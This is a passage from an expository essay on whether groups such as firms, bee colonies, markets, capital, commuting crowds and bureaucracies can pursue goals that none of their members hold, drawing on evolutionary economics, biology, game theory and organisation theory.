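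He asked readers to imagine thousands of motorists leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Eventually the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might admire their drivers' foresight. If somebody then moves the petrol to a different road, some of the stranded drivers can set off again. The traffic pattern has adapted, although no driver has changed course.

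Alchian also thought that managers copy firms that seem to be doing well, and that a manager who copies badly may hit on something better by accident. He didn't claim that the survivors make the largest possible profit. They only have to make enough, and what is enough depends on their competitors. (Firms can even survive by methods that leave all of them worse off.)

Alchian's drivers never turn off their roads, and the economist Sidney Winter argued in 1964 that the comparison with natural selection depends on this kind of persistence. Suppose half of an industry's capital is in firms with a careful purchasing rule, which lets them grow by 10 per cent a year, and the other half is in firms that don't grow. If every firm keeps its rule, the careful firms will have about 87 per cent of the capital after 20 years. But if every firm chooses its rule by tossing a coin each January, its growth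 last year will be unrelated to its rule this year, so on average half the capital will follow the careful rule every year.

For the careful rule to spread, profitable firms also have to expand, or other firms have to copy them. Neither happens if the owners spend their profits on country houses and tell nobody how they buy their supplies. Winter and Richard Nelson later called the habits that persist in a firm "routines" and compared them to genes. A routine can survive a complete change of staff, because newcomers learn it from the people they work with, and it can spread to another firm when an employee moves there. None of these people has to know that the routine keeps the firm in business.

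Alchian and Winter supply the kind of mechanism Elster asked for, so a firm's routines can have functions that its members have never thought of. It is less clear whether this gives the firm the goal of making a profit. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Nelson and Winter warned that competition thoroughly tests routines only in conditions that last for a long time. There is no reason to expect the surviving routines to work in new conditions. A firm that wanted to make a profit would look for a new routine when the old one began to lose money, whereas a firm that had merely inherited a profitable routine might keep using it until the firm went bankrupt.

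### Unity of purpose

The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that natural selection doesn't aim at anything, and that it doesn't reliably maximise any quantity except under restrictive assumptions. This may also count against the idea that the process of selection among firms itself has the goal because it finds the profitable ones whatever the conditions. Okasha thinks biologists do better to treat the things that evolve as agents. They can usefully say that a bird builds a nest in order to raise chicks, and ask what it would do next if it wanted as many surviving chicks as possible.

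Okasha holds that this way of thinking suits an organism only if the organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits contribute to a single overall goal. If the traits work against each other, there is no good answer to what the organism is trying to do. Most organisms have this unity because the cells in a body nearly always reproduce or die together, but most groups of animals lack it because one member can do well at another's expense.

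For example, suppose there are two groups of ten animals, with eight helpers in group A and two in group B. Every animal has 1 offspring, plus 0.2 for each helper in its group, but a helper has 0.5 fewer because helping is hard work. Offspring take after their parents.

| | Helpers before | Offspring of each helper | Offspring of each non-helper | Total offspring | Helpers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
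| Group A | 80% | 2.1 | 2.6 | 22 | 76.4% |
| Group B | 20% | 0.9 | 1.4 | 13 | 13.8% |
| Both | 50% | | | 35 | 53.1% |

Helpers become rarer in each group and yet more common overall, since the group with more helpers has more offspring. An equation due to the geneticist George Price separates the two effects. If p is the proportion of helpers in a group, W is the average number of offspring per member and W̄ is the average of W over the groups, then

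change in the overall proportion = Cov(W, p)/W̄ + E(W × Δp)/W̄

Cov(W, p) measures the extent to which groups with more helpers have more offspring. The other term averages the change within each group, Δp, giving more weight to groups with more offspring. Here selection between groups adds 7.7 percentage points and selection within them subtracts 4.6, giving the rise of 3.1 points.

The biologists Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen used this equation in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009) to ask when a group evolves as though it were maximising its own success. In the example above, selection acts between the groups, but neither group is evolving that way. Every helper adds 2 offspring to its group and has 0.5 fewer of its own, so a group does best if all ten animals help, yet the proportion of helpers is falling in both groups. Gardner and Grafen showed that a group corresponds to a single maximising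 agent only if there is no selection within it, which can happen if its members are genetically identical or completely prevented from competing. If the animals in each group had to share all their offspring equally, the proportion of helpers would stop falling within each group and would rise to 57.7 per cent overall.

### Bees and employees

Insect colonies come closer to this condition than most groups, but they don't fully meet it. Strassmann and Queller (2007) write in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* that the members of a colony have a common purpose but also act at cross purposes. Workers and queens benefit from different ratios of males to females, and potential queens fight to head the colony. Workers try to produce sons, and other workers often stop them.

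The conflict over sons shows how a group can suppress competition when none of its members cares about the group. Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker who has never mated can still have sons. Her relatedness to a son, which measures how likely they are to share a gene by descent, is 1/2. Her relatedness to the queen's sons, who are her brothers, is 1/4. Her average relatedness to the sons of other workers depends on how many males the queen has mated with. If there were k of them, with equal shares of the offspring, it is

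1/8 + 1/(4k)

If the queen has mated with one male, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 3/8, compared with 1/4 to the queen's sons, so the worker passes on more of her genes by letting other workers' sons live in place of the queen's. If the queen has mated with ten males, relatedness to other workers' sons falls to 0.15, and the worker passes on more of her genes by eating the other workers' eggs. The biologist Francis Ratnieks worked this out in 1988. Honeybee queens mate with many males, and honeybee workers do eat each other's eggs.

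Gardner and Grafen concluded that such policing is not an adaptation of the group. It spreads while the workers' interests still conflict, because it benefits the genes of the workers who do it. Biologists can treat the colony as a unit only after the policing has succeeded. So a unified purpose can't explain the arrangements that first unified the group.

Their theory also assumed that groups have no class structure, as Twyman and Gardner (2026) point out. Insect colonies have pronounced classes, since queens reproduce and most workers don't. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover the colonies that biologists first called "superorganisms". This makes it harder to use ants as proof that selection can turn many agents into one, though colonies still find food and defend nests in the flexible way that Pettit describes.

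Human institutions are much further from meeting this condition. A worker bee has few ways to pass on her genes except through her colony, but an employee can get promoted by taking credit for a colleague's work, and if the firm fails as a result, he can move to a rival and take the habit with him. He may also belong to a union, a church and a political party, each of which needs something different from him. Newcomers may imitate whoever gets promoted, so a habit can spread inside a firm even if it makes the firm less likely to survive, just as non-helpers spread in both groups of animals.

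Firms have ways to limit this. Law partners can split their profits equally, which leaves nothing to gain from stealing a colleague's client. But equal sharing worked in the calculation above because the animals shared the burden of helping as well as the benefit, whereas partners who split the profits still work different hours. Training, audits and fixed salaries may also help. As with the bees' policing, we can't assume that these measures arose because they benefit the group. A senior partner may have demanded audits because he suspected the others of cheating him.

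Gardner and Grafen's result is about genes, but routines spread in other ways. People can retrain a whole department in a week, and a restaurant chain can open 50 branches that follow the same manual, making the branches more alike than the members of most animal families. The result is also about what selection produces alone, so it doesn't rule out a group with internal rivalries having a goal that people designed for it, as the smuggler did.

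*Cooperation cognition and the elusive role of joint agency* (2025) argues that some forms of joint action, and the evolution of cooperation itself, don't require complex cognition, though it accepts that rich mental capacities may explain much of human cooperation. Its argument makes it more plausible that people sometimes fall into cooperative patterns they don't understand, but a cooperative pattern needn't have a goal, as the example of the herders showed.

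### From a function to a goal

Selection can therefore preserve a useful habit in a group without giving the group a goal. To give it a goal, selection would have to preserve a way to detect when an outcome fails and restore it. The villages whose marriage and inheritance customs keep their population within what the land can feed could have either a goal or only a useful habit.

Suppose each village has an unchanging custom that sets a minimum age for marriage. Villages where the age was too low outgrew their land and starved, and people from the surviving villages moved in, bringing their own custom. The minimum age now has the function of limiting the population. If a new crop disease halves the harvest, every village will keep its custom, and many will starve. The region may recover as the villages with the highest minimum age take over the empty land, but no village will have responded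 to the disease. The region will have adapted the way the traffic did on the roads out of Chicago.

Now suppose the villagers believe their ancestors forbid a wedding while the granary is less than half full, and that they want younger sons to leave home after two lean years. When the disease comes, the granaries empty, the weddings stop and the sons leave. The village responds within a few years and in more than one way, depending on how full the granaries are. If selection preserved these customs because they prevented famine, it has given the village a goal that nobody in it holds or knows about.

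The goal is still fragile. A couple who marry in secret will have more children than their neighbours, and if those children grow up to do the same, secret marriage will spread within the group until the custom disappears. The custom might last if the neighbours had to help feed the children and therefore reported secret weddings. Worker bees eat eggs laid by other workers for much the same reason.

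An individualist will say that the villagers' religious beliefs explain everything they do, and for any single wedding that is true. The two customs together would be better evidence of a goal. If a new priest allowed weddings in lean years, the granary would stay low for longer and more sons would leave, so one custom would partly make up for the loss of the other. Someone who knew only the villagers' beliefs about weddings would have no reason to expect this. But someone who knew the beliefs behind both customs and kept track of the grain could predict it without mentioning a goal of the village.

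## Do markets and whole societies pursue anything?

The imagined village had two customs that partly made up for each other's failures. An economy consists of millions of people who mostly never meet, and nobody arranged their habits to keep a granary full. Yet people often talk as if an economy wants something and resists when it doesn't get it. The online essay *Is the Invisible Hand an agent?* notes that they do this especially when a market adapts to an attempt to control it.

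Suppose a city caps rents at 800 a month when tenants would pay 1,000. Landlords begin to charge 200 a month for an old sofa. The city bans that, so they ask for a large payment for the keys. Each landlord wants the extra 200 and can find a tenant who will pay it, which makes the market look like an agent trying one means after another to restore the old price. If the city's largest employer then closes and nobody will pay more than 700, nothing in the market tries to get back to 1,000, because the price only ever returned to what landlords and tenants were willing to agree on.

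Hayek denied that a market has a purpose of its own, whereas Karl Marx wrote about capital as though it had one.

### Orders and organisations

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek distinguished two kinds of order. People set up an organisation, such as a firm or an army, for a purpose. A spontaneous order forms without anyone arranging it, because its parts follow rules in responding to their immediate surroundings. He compared this to iron filings on paper above a magnet, where we can predict the general pattern but not the position of each filing. Languages, morals and markets are spontaneous orders in his sense, and so is society as a whole, which contains firms, families and government.

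Hayek argued that because nobody created a spontaneous order, "the order as such also can have no purpose". But he also counted living organisms as spontaneous orders, so the same argument would imply that a dog can have no purposes, even when it wants its dinner. The lack of a maker shows at most that nobody assigned the market a purpose, as the town did for its traffic light. Hayek did allow biologists' shorthand, in which the parts of an order act "purposively" if their actions tend to preserve or restore it, though he preferred to call this a function.

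Hayek's other argument is better. A household decides how to spend its limited money according to a single ranking of its needs, which might put medicine before wine. A market has no such ranking. It serves the separate ends of everyone who trades in it, so one family may buy wine while another goes without medicine, and Hayek accepted that a market can't ensure that more important needs come first. People even help to achieve ends they would reject if they knew of them, as when a teetotal farmer's barley ends up in whisky. Hayek therefore disliked calling a market an "economy", a word that properly describes a household or a firm, and coined "catallaxy" instead, from a Greek verb meaning "to exchange".

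If everyone's wants changed overnight, a market would start to serve the new wants, and nothing would restore the old pattern of production. A household that wanted a new roof, by contrast, would find another way to pay for it if its first plan failed. Markets also have plenty of negative feedback, in which people respond to a gap between what they expected and what happened by reducing the gap. A baker who expected to sell 100 loaves and sold 80 will bake fewer tomorrow, but he is only reducing the gap between his own expectations and his own sales. The grain office compared the town's whole stock with a target, whereas nobody in a market has to compare its overall result with anything.

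A more general goal, such as keeping trade going, belongs to the government rather than the market, because the government is an organisation and knows what it is doing. Hayek came close to giving the market such a goal when he wrote that the members of a large society share one instrumental purpose, which is to secure an order that improves everybody's prospects. He compared government to the maintenance squad of a factory, which makes none of the products but keeps the machinery running. If thieves make the roads unsafe, a government can send patrols, and if the patrols take bribes, it can replace them.

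Hayek also thought that a group could switch between the two kinds of order. A tribe may usually live by its customs, without commands, and then hunt or fight under a chief. So a whole society might pursue a goal for a while, though if the chief decides everything, the goal may be only his.

A critique in Cato Unbound accepts the distinction between constructed and spontaneous orders as useful but objects to Hayek's using it to justify a preference for spontaneous ones. This objection does not affect his claim about purposes, because a market might have no goal even if it would be better for everyone to agree on one and organise production around it.

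Pettit's conditions for a human group agent include a voice that can commit the group. They seem to exclude a free market, since nobody can make a promise on behalf of the wheat trade. A command economy comes closer to meeting them, because planners tell every factory what to produce. But if the factories only carry out orders, they are like the marionette, and the planning office is a better candidate for the agent than the economy. Lacking a voice doesn't rule out simpler goals, since an ant colony has no voice either. To rule those out for a market, we need an argument like Hayek's that a market has no ranking of ends.

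### Capital

Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, compared two ways of using money. In the first, a farmer sells a quarter of corn (an old measure of volume) for £3 and buys clothes with the money. Marx wrote this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. It ends when the farmer has something to wear. In the second, a merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. This is

M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM

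The merchant starts and ends with money, so the exchange would be pointless without the increase, ΔM. The trading also has no natural end. A farmer needs only so many clothes, but a merchant who has turned £100 into £110 still has a limited sum and the same reason to put it back into trade. If every round adds 10 per cent, £100 becomes about £259 after ten rounds.

Marx concluded that value itself is the active factor in this process. It alternately takes the form of money and goods, and its expansion is "its own movement". In German he called it an "automatic subject", which the classic English translation renders as an "automatically active character". Micaloni (2024) argues that "automatic" here means that capital can set itself in motion, not that it responds mechanically to something outside it.

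Cotton and coins move only when people buy and sell, and Marx described the capitalist as "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". The circuit consists in the growth of value, which the owner takes up as his own aim. An individualist could say that the goal is therefore just the owner's. Marx's answer depends on his later argument that competition forces owners to keep expanding their capital merely to preserve it.

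Suppose two mills each spend 9 pence to make a yard of cloth and sell it for 10. One owner saves his profits, buys a machine that reduces his costs to 7 pence, and lowers his price to 8. The other owner, who has spent his profits, has to match that price to keep his customers, and now loses a penny on every yard. He must find the money for a machine or close. The first owner has to keep improving too, since a third mill may soon undercut him. Both might be happier if every mill stayed at its present size, but neither can safely stop growing alone. If one of them sells his mill, the new owner will face the same pressure.

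Mill owners will reinvest whether they are greedy, bored or pious, because those who don't will lose their mills. They may therefore have to pursue growth to keep their position, even if they would never have chosen it as an end. But footbinding put families under similar pressure, and it can be explained without any goal beyond those of the families.

Whether capital as a whole has the goal of growing depends on what happens when something stops it from growing. If a law limits the size of mills, owners may buy a second mill or put their money into ships, so growth continues by other means. A slump is a harder test because cautious owners hoard money when trade is bad, and Marx observed that money withdrawn from circulation earns nothing more. Their suppliers then lose sales and become cautious too, so total capital may go on shrinking because each owner is protecting his own share. No part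 of the circuit detects this shrinkage and acts to reverse it. A central bank can, but its officials know what they are trying to do. A mill may have growth as a goal, but it is much less clear that capital as a whole does.

### Ten drivers

Game theory explains exactly how a crowd can act as if it had a goal that nobody in it holds. Ten drivers travel from a village to a town every morning. The main road always takes ten minutes. The other road crosses a narrow bridge and takes as many minutes as there are cars on it, so ten cars take ten minutes each. Every driver cares only about having a short journey.

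If five drivers take the bridge, each needs 5 minutes, while the others need 10. A driver who switches from the main road to the bridge needs only 6. Others will follow until nine cars are on the bridge. The last driver on the main road can't gain by switching, since the bridge would then take him 10 minutes as well. Having all ten cars on the bridge is also an equilibrium, for the same reason.

In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal found a number that always falls when a driver in such a game makes a switch that saves him time. With n cars on the bridge, it is

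Φ(n) = 10 × (10 − n) + (1 + 2 + … + n)

When one more driver moves to the bridge, the first part falls by 10 and the second rises by n + 1. The driver's own journey changes from 10 minutes to n + 1, which is the same difference. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley generalised the idea in 1996. They called a game a potential game if it has a function Φ that changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost or payoff whenever that player alone changes what he does:

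cᵢ(b, others) − cᵢ(a, others) = Φ(b, others) − Φ(a, others)

Here cᵢ is player i's cost, a and b are any two of his options, and the other players' choices stay fixed. Φ is the game's potential. If players switch one at a time, and only when it helps them, the potential falls with every switch. Ten cars can be distributed in only finitely many ways, so the switching must eventually stop, at an arrangement where nobody can gain by switching alone.

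| Cars on the bridge | Potential | Total minutes for all ten drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 65 | 75 |
| 6 | 61 | 76 |
| 8 | 56 | 84 |
| 9 | 55 | 91 |
| 10 | 55 | 100 |

The drivers reliably reach the lowest potential, 55, but not the lowest total travel time, 75 minutes. When the sixth driver moves to the bridge, he saves 4 minutes but delays five other people by a minute each. The potential includes his saving but not their delay. With ten cars on the bridge, the drivers spend as much total time travelling as they would if the bridge were closed.

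No driver wants to minimise the potential or has any reason to know about it. Together, the drivers also restore the minimum after a disturbance. If the police send four of the bridge drivers to the main road on Monday, there will be nine or ten cars on the bridge again by the end of the week. If a flood adds 3 minutes to the bridge route, two or three drivers will go back to the main road, and the resulting split minimises the potential of the new game.

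The crowd passes the crude test for a goal, and it changes its behaviour when the effects of its actions change. It could still have a goal even though nothing in it represents the potential. A driver who works out that he could save 4 minutes has in effect measured how much the potential would fall if he switched, though he doesn't think of it that way.

The definition of the potential makes it doubtful that the crowd has a goal. When a driver switches routes, the potential changes by the same amount as his travel time, so no experiment could show the crowd lowering the potential through a switch that made that driver worse off. "The crowd minimises the potential" and "each driver switches when it saves him time" therefore predict the same moves. For an interpretationist who wants the group's goal to predict more than the members' goals do, the potential only makes the calculation easier.

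The potential is also an odd thing to want. The 55 minutes aren't anyone's travelling time, and adding 1,000 to every value of Φ would give another valid potential for the same game. Φ ranks the ways of dividing the cars between two given roads, but it can't be used to judge whether the crowd does better with a wider bridge. Someone whose goal is to get to work early can make that kind of comparison, such as which of two cities suits her better.

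Suppose the town introduces a toll on the bridge that bothers each driver as much as 4.5 extra minutes would. With five cars on the bridge, a sixth driver would face 6 minutes plus the toll, which is worse than taking the main road. The five already there face the equivalent of 9.5 minutes, so they stay. Total travel time drops to 75 minutes, and the potential of the new game is lowest at five cars. The drivers still want only a cheap and quick journey, and reducing the total time is the town's goal.

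Many games have no potential. Suppose a pickpocket and a policeman each choose between two squares. The policeman wants to be in the same square as the pickpocket, who wants to avoid him. When they are in the same square, the pickpocket leaves. The policeman follows, the pickpocket goes back, and the policeman follows again. After four moves they are where they began, and each move benefited the man who made it. A potential would have had to fall four times and end at its original value, which is impossible. The pair never settles and doesn't even appear to be minimising anything.

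### An economy as one person

Economists often simplify a model by replacing all the consumers in a country with a single "representative" consumer. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved results that imply this is not always legitimate. If it were, an economy of rational people would behave as one rational person would, and an interpretationist would have some reason to treat it as an agent.

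Two people are enough to show the difficulty. A baker owns 120 loaves and a fisherman owns 120 fish. The baker always eats two loaves with each fish, and the fisherman always eats two fish with each loaf. Each can trade at a given price and wants to eat as much as possible in his preferred proportions.

| Price of a loaf | The baker wants | The fisherman wants | Together they want |
|---|---|---|---|
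| 2 fish | 96 loaves, 48 fish | 30 loaves, 60 fish | 126 loaves, 108 fish |
| ½ fish | 60 loaves, 30 fish | 48 loaves, 96 fish | 108 loaves, 126 fish |

If the last column described one person's choices, he could not be consistent and have fixed tastes. When a loaf costs 2 fish, his goods are worth 360 fish. He chooses 126 loaves and 108 fish, although 108 loaves and 126 fish would cost only 342. So he seems to prefer the first basket. When a loaf costs half a fish, his goods are worth 180 fish, and he chooses the second basket, although the first would cost only 171. The baker and the fisherman are each consistent, but their combined choices are not, because expensive bread makes the baker richer and he likes bread more than the fisherman does.

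The market doesn't correct itself either. At a price of one fish per loaf, the two men want exactly as many loaves and fish as there are. If the price rises to two fish, they want 126 loaves but there are only 120, and the shortage pushes the price up further. If the price falls to half a fish, there are 12 loaves too many, and the surplus pushes the price down further. Unlike a crowd of drivers, which returns to its equilibrium, this market moves away from the only price at which both men could buy what they want.

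The theorem generalises the example. Economists write z(p) for excess demand, which is the amount of each good that everyone together wants at prices p, minus the amount available. If all consumers are rational and have ordinary preferences, z has three properties:

- It is continuous, so small changes in prices cause small changes in what people want.
- Multiplying all prices by the same number changes nothing.
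- The total value of excess demand is zero, p · z(p) = 0, because people plan to spend exactly what their goods are worth. (At the price of 2, they are 6 loaves short, worth 12 fish, and have 12 fish too many.)

Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed that, leaving aside prices close to zero, any function with these three properties is the excess demand of some economy of rational consumers, with no more consumers than goods. The consumers' rationality therefore implies little else about excess demand. Such an economy may have many equilibria, and its prices may cycle without reaching any of them.

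Alan Kirman's 1992 paper *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* uses these results against the representative consumer. An economy of rational people need not behave like one rational person. Kirman argued that even if the totals fit a single person's choices, that person may respond to a new tax differently from the real population. The representative may even prefer one situation to another when every real consumer prefers the opposite.

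Economists construct the representative agent to match totals they have already seen. If it then wrongly predicts the effect of a tax, its preferences lack the stability under changed conditions that real preferences would have. In that case, a preference that it has and no member shares is poor evidence that the group has a goal of its own.

The theorem shows what can happen in an economy, not what usually happens. If the baker and the fisherman both ate one loaf with each fish, moving wealth from one to the other would not change what they buy in total, and together they would behave like one person. Real populations fall somewhere between this case and the theorem's. Knowing that each person is rational is therefore not enough to treat an economy as an agent. One also needs evidence about the particular people in it and how wealth is divided among them.

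### The purpose of a system

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, offered a much quicker way to find a system's purpose with his maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. People often quote it to argue that an institution really aims at a result its leaders deplore. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends the maxim as a starting assumption, taking it to mean that "the machine is never broken" and that an institution's effects are exactly what it was designed to produce.

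In April 2025, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attacked the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. If it were true, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, the purpose of the Ukrainian army would be to get stuck in a stalemate, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. But the hospital tries to cure everyone and often fails because cancer is hard to cure, and the buses' emissions are a side effect. Alexander complained that people use the maxim to pick out the worst thing a system does and accuse somebody of intending it.

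Many readers defended Beer, and Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, named after the maxim's initials. One reader quoted what Alexander took to be an earlier version of the maxim, that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. Alexander's counterexample was Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. People who know that its purpose is to keep them out will expect it to question security staff and intercept messages, which they could not predict if they refused to consider purposes that a system fails to achieve.

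The most popular defence was the more modest claim that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, perhaps it succeeds at another purpose that matters more to the people in charge. Alexander agreed that this is worth considering but objected that the maxim presents one possible explanation as the only one.

A better defence comes from Beer's work as a consultant. As one reader pointed out, managers can protect a failing procedure indefinitely by repeating what it is for. Suppose a benefits office introduces a long form to prevent fraud, but the form catches almost none and drives away a third of the people entitled to help. Whenever somebody complains, the director says the form is there to prevent fraud. Under the maxim, he has to talk about what the form does. If he keeps it after seeing the figures, he has at least accepted those results, though that doesn't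 mean he is aiming for them.

Another reader cited the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who advised inferring a system's purpose by watching how it behaves for a while. The reader thought modern capitalism could have the purpose of changing the climate in this sense, because capitalism seems to adapt and carry on when people push against it. Alexander conceded that such language makes sense for a system that nobody designed and that contains no humans. It is hard to see why the presence of humans should matter. Their intentions are a rival explanation of what a system does, but that explanation may fail in some systems.

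Beer was right that we have to look at a system's behaviour to learn what it pursues, and that a charter or mission statement doesn't settle it. But his maxim is wrong to count everything the system happens to do. We also need to know what it would do if something got in its way. If a drug stops working, the hospital tries another one, but if a new treatment raised the cure rate to 80 per cent, nobody would try to bring it back down to two-thirds. Buses take a different route when a street is closed, but nobody looks for another way to emit carbon dioxide when the city buys electric buses. This test gives the same answers as Alexander in both cases, and it doesn't rely on what the managers say.

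The same test casts doubt on the claim about the climate. Coal companies may lobby against solar power, but a factory that switches to solar because it is cheaper has no reason to emit more elsewhere to make up for the reduction. Emissions persist as long as burning fuel is the cheapest way for many people to get what they want.

An outcome with several causes can persist after one is removed, even if no system is pursuing it. Astral Codex Ten lists six reasons for high housing prices in the United States, among them residents who want quiet suburbs, environmentalists who want to protect open land, and investors who need somewhere to store their wealth. If a city removes one obstacle to building and prices hardly fall, perhaps the other five causes are only doing what they did before, though officials may feel that the system is fighting them. If the system were pursuing high prices, some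 of those causes would have to grow stronger in response. For example, residents who had relied on the old rule might start to file lawsuits against new buildings. Officials would still have to find out whether this resistance came from anything more than the residents' own wish for a quiet street.

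## Do real organisations follow goals that nobody in them chose?

Finding out who wanted what is easier in an organisation than in a housing market. Committees keep minutes, staff send emails, and a public inquiry can make people explain both under oath. Even so, scholars who study organisations disagree about whose behaviour they are studying. According to Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, one of the field's standing debates is whether organisational behaviour is mainly individual or collective action.

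### Bargains and constraints

Richard Cyert and James March tried to explain how people make decisions in the real world, which they thought economists had neglected (Augier, *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*, 2009). In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they wrote, "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They still needed to say what firms pursue, so they described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who bargain over what it will do.

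Suppose a sales manager wants ten weeks' stock in the warehouse so that no customer has to wait, and an accountant wants two weeks' stock because stock ties up money. They settle on six. If the stock falls to four weeks' worth, the staff order more, so by the thin definition the firm has a goal of holding six weeks' stock. Neither the manager nor the accountant would have chosen that goal alone, but both agreed to it and know what it is.

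Cyert and March also thought that firms live with conflicting goals by attending to them one at a time. A factory may keep production steady until customers complain, then rush out special orders until the production manager complains. The conflict can last for years because nobody has to consider both demands together.

Herbert Simon, in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), doubted that an organisation's decisions usually aim at any one thing. A decision has to satisfy many requirements, and he thought the choice of which one to call the goal was largely arbitrary. His example was finding the cheapest adequate diet. Suppose a mill mixes animal feed from maize, which is 10 per cent protein and costs 20 coins a sack, and soya, which is 40 per cent protein and costs 50. A mixture that is one-third soya contains 20 per cent protein and costs 30 coins a sack. It is both the cheapest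 feed with at least 20 per cent protein and the highest-protein feed that costs no more than 30 coins, so either low cost or high protein could be called the mill's goal.

A change in prices would distinguish the two goals. If soya rises to 80 coins, a mill that wants the cheapest feed with 20 per cent protein will keep the same mixture and pay 40 coins. A mill that wants the richest feed for 30 coins will halve the soya and accept 15 per cent protein. But perhaps the mill has neither goal, only a buyer who is not allowed to spend more than 30 coins and a vet who is not allowed to approve less than 20 per cent protein. Then no mixture satisfies both, and somebody has to decide which limit to relax, because the mill's existing rules don't settle it.

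Simon attributed such limits to roles. The buyer's price ceiling comes with his job, whatever his reasons for taking it, and his successor will have the same ceiling. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* similarly describes profit as an amount that a firm has to earn before it gives priority to other aims. A set of roles can therefore produce a steady result that nobody in those roles cares about, though somebody once set each limit and the staff know what the limits are.

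According to a more recent argument, organisations can have goals even when their members want different things. These goals are like money, which works only because people expect others to accept it. A hospital has the goal of shorter waiting times if enough of its decision-makers believe that it has this goal, and believe that their colleagues think so too. Some staff may find the goal inspiring, and others may serve it because their contracts require them to. A courier who delivers to the hospital may serve the goal without knowing about it, because a manager designed the job to do so.

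At the extreme, only the person in charge might know the goal, as with the smuggler and her drivers. Such secrecy would be inefficient, because workers who had to make their own choices would often choose wrongly. The argument still allows an organisation to have a goal that almost none of its members know, as long as the people in charge know it. But it can't show that an organisation has a goal nobody holds, because it takes the goal to consist in people's beliefs about it.

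### Goals that drift

The sociologist Robert Michels had been a member of the German Social Democratic Party, which was committed to equality and the overthrow of capitalism. In *Political Parties* (1911) he tried to explain why a few officials ran the party and why it had become so cautious. A mass party can't gather all its members in one room, so it employs people to manage its funds, edit its newspapers and negotiate. These officials become hard to replace because they acquire skills and information that ordinary members lack. Many of them had been manual workers and would have had to return to the factory if they lost their posts. Michels concluded that "from a means, organization becomes an end", since the officials avoided attempting a revolution in case the government banned the party and seized its money.

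The officials wanted to keep their jobs, and some of them believed that socialism depended on the party's survival. Either motive explains their caution without assuming that the party had a goal of its own. Michels also overstated his case when he called the rule of the few an iron law. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an exception, the American printers' union, where two parties competed for office and those in power often lost.

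In 1940 Robert Merton described how officials can come to treat a rule as an end in itself, which he called "displacement of goals". His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship in 1927, but the Department of Labor ruled that he hadn't lived in the country for five continuous years, because he had been in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition. Merton argued that a bureaucracy needs reliable officials, so it trains them to follow rules strictly and rewards them for it, until they follow the rules even when this defeats the rules' purpose.

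The officials wanted to apply the rule correctly, and Balchen's exclusion was a by-product that nobody needed to want. If Congress had made an exception for polar expeditions, the same officials would presumably have approved his application, and the department would not have looked for another way to refuse him.

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis faced a different problem because it succeeded. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and its volunteers raised money for research and patient care through the March of Dimes. The research led to Jonas Salk's vaccine, which came into use in 1955, but the Foundation still had its staff, its donors and thousands of local chapters. In *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills argued that it was well placed to take up another cause, partly because many of its volunteers valued it as more than a campaign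 against one disease. In 1958 it announced a new programme that included birth defects and arthritis.

An observer who assumed that the Foundation wanted to survive would have predicted this, but so would one who knew that its leaders and volunteers enjoyed their work and thought it useful. The leaders themselves chose the new cause and announced it publicly. Organisations also do not always look for a new purpose. The Anti-Corn Law League, which campaigned against British tariffs on grain, suspended its work in 1846 after Parliament voted to repeal them. Only organisations that carry on have a later history to study, so the will to survive may look more common than it is, much as the surviving firms in Alchian's argument look more far-sighted than they were.

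### Decisions without a goal

In all these cases somebody wanted something definite, but Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen argued in 1972 that some organisations, including many universities, make decisions without settled goals. People come and go, they don't quite know what they want, and they bring their own problems and favourite solutions to whatever meeting is on. Cohen and his colleagues compared the meeting to a garbage can into which people throw these problems and solutions.

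They tested the idea with a computer simulation of ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. The choices and problems arrive during the first ten periods. In each period, every decision-maker works on the choice that seems closest to completion among those open to him, and the program attaches each problem to a choice by a similar rule. A choice goes through once

0.6 × (total energy spent on it) ≥ (total energy required by the problems attached to it)

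In one version, each decision-maker supplies 0.55 units of energy per period, and an easy problem requires 1.1. Suppose three governors are discussing a new library, and others have raised two easy problems, a leaking roof and a shortage of parking. Together the problems require 2.2 units, and the governors' combined effective contribution is 0.99 per period. After three periods they have contributed 2.97, which is enough to approve the library and solve both problems. But if both problems move to the budget debate after two periods, no problems remain to delay the decision, so the governors approve the library immediately without solving either one.

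Cohen, March and Olsen used "flight" for a choice made after its problems have moved to another choice, and "oversight" for one made before any problem becomes attached to it. In 324 simulation runs with different workloads and rules about who could work on what, both were common. Solving problems was the usual way of making decisions mainly when the workload was light or the rules stopped problems from moving between choices. Important choices were less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones.

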